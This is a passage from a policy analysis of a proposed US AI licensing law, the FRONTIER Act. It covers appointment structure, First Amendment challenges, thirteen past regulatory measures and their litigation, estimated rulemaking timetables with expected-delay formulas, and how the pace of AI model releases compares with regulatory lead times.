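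The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by putting the work inside Commerce, under a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the Secretary alone would appoint this official, whereas the President appoints the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's consent. The post attributes this to an earlier draft, which gave the job to the director of the department's AI centre. The arrangement is probably constitutional. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a department head to appoint health experts whose recommendations bind insurers, because he could overrule them and dismiss them at will. But Senate confirmation would give an official with so much power over a major industry more independence and more standing with Congress.

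### Free speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the algorithms used to train a model as speech, but probably not the model's weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and weights resemble the second kind. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so a department should prepare to defend its rule as though models were protected speech.

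Requiring a licence before someone can speak is a prior restraint, which courts distrust because it stops speech before anyone has heard it. Courts allow some licensing systems, but the agency must follow clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. These requirements come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, and paragraph (d) of the sample clause is written to meet them.

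The legal test also depends on whether the rule targets the content of speech. A limit on training computation applies regardless of what the model later writes, so a court would probably ask only whether the rule is substantially related to an important government interest. A rule that requires testing whether a model will explain how to make a virus more infectious targets the content of its answers, so the government might have to show that its interest is compelling and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary.

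Mark and Scher think a licensing rule could pass even the harder test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful skills such as international law, without proving that an attack was imminent. The comparison is useful but imperfect because those organizations had already killed people, while the harm from a new model is a prediction. Mark and Scher acknowledge that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract. Evidence that a particular model helps people make biological weapons would be much more persuasive.

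Several lower courts have upheld limits on software because of what it does. One let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, and another upheld restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns. A developer could reply that safety training changes a language model in ways nobody fully understands, so training a model to pass a mandatory test might also alter how it discusses politics or medicine. That objection would be stronger if the department told developers how to train their models than if it only tested the results.

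An emergency order is harder to defend than a licence because it stops a model's output first and allows review later. The FRONTIER Act allows a lawsuit during the first 45 days if it claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, "violates the Constitution of the United States". It is unclear whether that covers a developer who accepts that the section is valid but argues that a particular order violates the First Amendment. If it does not, the developer could wait more than six weeks for a judge to hear the claim, and that delay could give a court a reason to strike the section down.

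## The cases compared, and a timetable for an AI licensing rule

On middle estimates, an AI licensing rule could be written and survive in court in 26 months if a new statute orders an interim final rule. It would take about 62 months under a new statute with ordinary notice and comment, and about 74 under an older general statute, where it might not survive at all. These estimates come from a small and uneven set of cases.

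### Thirteen measures side by side

The table counts full months. The two columns on court rulings count from the date the government published, adopted or issued the measure.

| Measure | Authority relied on | Procedure | Proposal to final rule | To first stay or ruling | To latest ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette rule, 1996 | Definitions of "drug" and "device" | Notice and comment | 12 | 7 | 42 | Struck down |
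| Chemical plant security, 2007 | Explicit order from Congress | Interim final rule, with comments on a draft | 3 | – | – | In force until the authority expired in 2023 |
| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | "Best system of emission reduction" | Notice and comment | 16 | 3 | 80 | Stayed, repealed, then held unlawful |
| E-cigarette rule, 2016 | Explicit | Notice and comment | 24 | 14 | 43 | Upheld |
| Herring monitors, 2020 | "Necessary and appropriate" measures | Notice and comment | 15 | 16 | 65 | Upheld, with an appeal pending in early 2026 |
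| Workplace vaccination, 2021 | Emergency power over workplace dangers | Emergency standard | – | 0 | 2 | Stayed, then withdrawn |
| Vaccination in Medicare and Medicaid facilities, 2021 | Conditions on federal health funding | Interim final rule | – | 0 | 2 | Allowed to take effect |
| Net neutrality, 2024 | Power over "telecommunications services" | Notice and comment | 6 | 2 | 8 | Struck down |
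| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Export act | Interim final rule | – | – | – | Abandoned by a new administration after 118 days |
| Tariffs, 2025 | Power to "regulate" imports in an emergency | Executive orders | – | 3 | 12 | Struck down |
| Foreign truck drivers, 2025 | Power over commercial driving licences | Interim final rule, then a final rule | 4 (interim to final) | 1 | 1 | Interim rule stayed, final rule under challenge |
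| Stablecoin standards, 2026 | Explicit | Notice and comment | 7 | – | – | Final, with no court ruling yet |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export act | Private letter | – | – | – | Lifted after 18 days with no ruling |

In the two long lawsuits that agencies won, the challengers had conceded the agency's basic power and disputed only how the agency had used it. By 2019, Nicopure accepted that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes, and the herring boat owners accepted that the Fisheries Service could make them carry monitors. The vaccination rule for Medicare and Medicaid facilities was similar, since the health department already set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money.

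In the government's five clearest defeats, the first dispute was more basic: whether the statute covered the subject at all. Courts held that the laws did not cover tobacco, the national mix of power plants, a disease that spreads mostly outside work, broadband or tariffs. A licensing act that named AI models would put the Commerce Department in the position the FDA had in 2019.

The pattern has exceptions. The FCC had explicit and undisputed power to regulate telecommunications services, yet the agency lost because the court put broadband in a different category. The herring rule has survived so far even though the statute has no clause on who pays for a monitor on a herring boat. Judge Smith wrote that Congress had "explicitly delegated discretionary authority" (Bloomberg Law, *Fishermen’s Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*, 2025), but he found that authority in the words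 "necessary and appropriate". Whether authority counts as explicit therefore depends partly on how the court reads the statute, and a department can't be sure of that in advance.

Legal strength also did not determine how long a measure lasted. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, though no court ruled against it. The legal authority for the June 2026 letter was doubtful, but Anthropic withdrew both models the same day.

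These 13 measures can't be used to estimate the odds that an AI licensing rule would survive. They are well-known or instructive cases, whereas most major rules never end up in court. The Supreme Court also chooses nearly all of its cases, and often picks ones in which the lower courts disagree or the ruling below looks doubtful. Three of the rules had explicit authority and none of the three has lost, but no court has ruled on the validity of two of them. Even three court victories would prove little, because an agency with a 50 percent chance in each case would win three in a row one time in eight.

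Only the e-cigarette rule combined explicit authority with a completed court challenge. It took 125 months from the act to the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### Three timetables

Each cell below gives a short, a middle and a long figure in months, counted from the start of drafting. The figures don't include the time Congress needs to pass a new act.

| Stage | Older general statute | New statute, notice and comment | New statute, interim final rule and one appeals court |
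|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 10 / 18 / 44 | 6 / 18 / 44 | 3 / 4 / 7 |
| OIRA review of the proposal | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | – |
| Public comment | 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Answering comments and revising | 4 / 8 / 22 | 5 / 8 / 22 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| OIRA review of the final text | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| **Total to publication** | **17 / 32 / 77** | **15 / 32 / 77** | **6 / 9 / 15** |
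| Wait before taking effect | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| **Rule binds if there is no stay** | **19 / 34 / 79** | **17 / 34 / 79** | **8 / 11 / 17** |
| Lawsuit, counted from publication | 12 / 42 / 65 | 12 / 30 / 47 | 8 / 17 / 34 |
| **Lead time, and when the rule binds if a stay lasts until the ruling** | **29 / 74 / 142** | **27 / 62 / 124** | **14 / 26 / 49** |

Most of the rulemaking figures for the first two routes come from the 16 rules in GAO's 2009 audit. The middle half of those rules took 11 to 48 months from the start of work to a proposal, with a median of about 20, and then six to 29 months to become final, with a median of about 12. GAO's printed totals for two of the rules don't match the sum of their stages, so these figures use the stages. The short figures for a new statute with notice and comment are based on the OCC's stablecoin rule, which took 15 months under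 a one-year deadline.

Agency officials' accounts to GAO fit this range. Transportation officials estimated that they needed about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to a final rule, which is between the middle and long figures. SEC officials said some of their rules took no more than six months from proposal to final rule. Food and Drug Administration officials said a straightforward rulemaking takes three and a half to nearly four years. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule on human space flight, then a very new industry, may be the closest match in subject. It took 11 months to propose and another 12 to finish, so a first rule for a new technology can take much less time than the middle estimate.

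For OIRA, the long figure is the 90-day limit plus the 30-day extension. The middle figure of two months is between two averages. OIRA's reviews overall averaged 78 days in 2025, and Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016) found that its final-stage reviews of economically significant rules averaged 48 days between 1999 and 2015. Those final-stage reviews took about as long in the last months of an administration, so a department hurrying to finish before an inauguration shouldn't count on a quicker one.

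The totals for an interim final rule are also based on real cases. Homeland Security published its chemical rule in six months, and the FDA reissued its cigarette rule in nine. The long figure assumes that a department would take as long as the OCC did. The number of months given to each stage is an estimate.

The lawsuit figures differ because the routes lead through different courts. A challenge to a rule under an older statute would probably start in a district court and could easily reach the Supreme Court, as the cigarette case did after 42 months. The long figure for this route comes from the herring case, and the short one comes from the tariff case, in which the courts hurried. Under a new statute that named no court, a challenge might reach an appeals ruling in 30 months, as the herring case in Washington did. For challenges that a statute sends straight to the D.C. Circuit, the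 median is 17 months. Supreme Court review would add about 17 months to either of these last two routes, which gives their long figures of 47 and 34 months.

Adding up stages is a rough method, and the middle estimate for an ordinary rulemaking may be optimistic. It is nine months shorter than the median total of 41 months for the 16 rules in the audit, and the early-2016 average in Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) was about 46 months. The long estimates assume delays at every stage, but the e-cigarette rule took almost exactly as long as the long estimate for its route.

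Suppose the new Congress passes a licensing act on July 1, 2027, and drafting starts that day. Using middle estimates for each step, an interim final rule would bind companies from June 2028, and the D.C. Circuit would decide the court challenge in September 2029. An ordinary rule would bind companies from May 2030, and the court would decide the challenge in September 2032. A new President takes office in January 2029, so even the quickest route would probably need the support of two administrations.

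### The effect of a stay

A stay does not change the lead time of a rule that survives, but it changes what companies must do during the case. On middle figures, a stay lasting until the ruling would delay the effect of an interim final rule by 15 months, of an ordinary rule under a new statute by 28, and of a rule under an older statute by 40.

Companies would probably learn quite early whether they had to comply. Courts first blocked the Clean Power Plan, the net neutrality rules, both vaccination rules and the rule on truck drivers within four months. They took seven months to block most of the cigarette rule. The e-cigarette and herring rules stayed in force through years of litigation.

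The routes differ more in practice than their lead times suggest, because a court is more likely to stay a rule that rests on weak legal authority. If a court stayed a rule issued under an older statute but refused to stay an interim final rule issued under a new one, the rule under the older statute would bind companies after 74 months and the interim final rule after 11.

All these dates are when the duty legally starts. A department can give companies longer to apply, as the FDA did when it let existing e-cigarettes stay on sale. A new licensing system is likely to have a similar delay, because the department needs trained staff and a working application process before it can refuse anyone.

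### The cost of weak authority

If a court strikes a rule down, the department may have to start again. A simple formula puts a price on that risk:

Expected lead time = T1 + (1 − p) × T2

T1 is the time from the start of drafting to the first full judgment, p is the chance that the rule survives that judgment, and T2 is the time a second attempt would take. The formula assumes that the second attempt succeeds. The illustrative values are 42 months for T1, which would fit a 25-month rulemaking and a 17-month appeal, and 48 months for T2.

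The win rates in Goodwin and Holm give two possible values for p: 0.57 for all cases, and 0.89 for cases where the court found a grant of discretion. With p at 0.57, the expected lead time is 42 + 0.43 × 48, or about 63 months. With p at 0.89, it is 42 + 0.11 × 48, or about 47 months. Weak authority therefore adds about 15 months on average. By the same arithmetic, Congress could spend up to 15 extra months writing clearer language without delaying the rule on average.

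Under these assumptions, a rule would take 42 months if it survived and 90 if it did not. The 63-month average matches neither outcome and understates the delay if the rule fails. A department with a four-year term to work in might care more about the 43 percent chance of failure than about the average.

The table varies the inputs. The value 0.30 is a guess at the chances of a rule that rests on an old statute and faces the major questions doctrine.

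| Situation | T1 | T2 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.57 | p = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 42 | 48 | 76 | 63 | 47 |
| The court finds a mistake that the department can fix in two years | 42 | 24 | 59 | 52 | 45 |
| The second attempt must first wait for Congress, as with tobacco | 42 | 159 | 153 | 110 | 59 |
| Interim final rule under a new statute, tried twice | 26 | 26 | 44 | 37 | 29 |
| Older statute first, then notice and comment under a new one | 74 | 62 | 117 | 101 | 81 |

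The result depends heavily on T2. When a court finds that an agency lacks authority, a second attempt usually needs a new law, and Congress took 111 months to pass one after the Supreme Court's tobacco decision. Adding those months to the 48 for the rule raises the expected lead time at p = 0.57 from 63 months to 110. The last row is also too low because it allows no time for Congress to act.

The assumption that the second attempt always succeeds is also optimistic. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and each new one took T2, the expected lead time would be T1 + T2 × (1 − p) / p. That is 78 months at p = 0.57 and 48 months at p = 0.89, so the delay from weak authority would double from 15 months to 30.

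Neither value of p is a forecast for an AI rule. A win in that study did not always mean that the rule survived. The 89 percent also applies only after a court has found a grant of discretion, which the department can't know when it starts drafting. Suppose the department puts the chance of that finding at 80 percent. Without the finding, its chance of winning falls to 49 percent, the rate at which agencies won the remaining cases. Its overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 81 percent, and the expected lead time in the base case is 51 months instead of 47.

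### What can start early

Drafting offers the most room for an early start, because a department can study the subject before Congress passes an act. If the Commerce Department started 12 months before a licensing act passed, the lead time as defined here would stay the same, but an ordinary rule would bind companies 22 months after the act instead of 34. Some of that early work could be wasted if Congress changed the definition of a covered model at the last minute.

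OIRA can comment informally while the department drafts, and paperwork clearance runs alongside the other steps. According to GAO, the economic analysis for the proposal forms the basis for later analyses, so the department can finish the final one faster unless comments change the rule substantially. Staff can sort comments as they arrive. The wait before the rule takes effect overlaps with the lawsuit, so the timetable counts both from publication.

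Other steps have to happen in order. The public can't comment on the proposed rule until the department publishes it, and the department can't properly settle the final rule until the comment period closes. Courts generally wait for a final rule before they hear a challenge. The Supreme Court normally waits for the appeals court to rule, although it heard one of the two tariff cases early.

Internal approvals also tend to come one after another. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it tracks 14 milestones before it proposes a non-routine rule and only four or five afterward. A supportive agency head could shorten that process. GAO found that rules with a statutory or judicial deadline, or with management's backing, may move faster, while rules that raise new issues typically take longer. An AI licensing rule might well have a deadline and also raise many new issues.

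A department can also prepare a second rule while a court considers the first. The trucking agency did this when it took comments on its suspended interim rule and replaced it within five months. In the base case above, starting the second attempt 17 months before the judgment would cut T2 from 48 months to 31, and the expected lead time at p = 0.57 from 63 months to 55. Starting early helps if the court finds a procedural mistake or a poor explanation, but it does little if the department lacks authority, which only Congress can grant.

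### The pace of model releases

AI companies release models much faster than the government can write a rule about them. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts 14 flagship models released by Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22, or one every 19 days. The average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

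At one release every 19 days, the two companies would release about 18 more flagship models in the 11 months before an interim final rule took effect, about 54 in the 34 months before an ordinary rule did, and about 99 in the 62 months before an ordinary rule under a new statute had survived in court. This pace may well not hold for five years, but even at half the pace, they would release about 50 models in those 62 months.

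Other counts vary with the companies and models they include. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 23 flagship releases from seven companies in the first half of 2026, an average of eight days apart, compared with 38 days in 2023. Many of these releases are small improvements or cheaper versions. Tunguz, a technology investor, applied a stricter test in the summer of 2026 and counted only large jumps in the best score on an index of model performance. The median gap between those jumps was about three and a half months. At that rate, the best models would improve substantially about three times before an interim final rule took effect, and about ten times before an ordinary rule did.

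A licensing rule can cover any future model above a threshold, so new models alone do not make it obsolete. The more serious problems are that a company can release a dangerous model before the rule takes effect, and that the tests later models must pass may go out of date. By middle estimates, changing a test through notice and comment takes about 12 months after the department proposes the change, enough time for three or four large jumps in performance.

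The pace of releases also affects licensing decisions. If the department had 60 days to decide each application and Anthropic released a flagship model every 26 days, two or three of the company's applications would usually be pending at once. The department would need enough staff to test several models in parallel, or a quicker procedure for models that differ little from ones it has already licensed.
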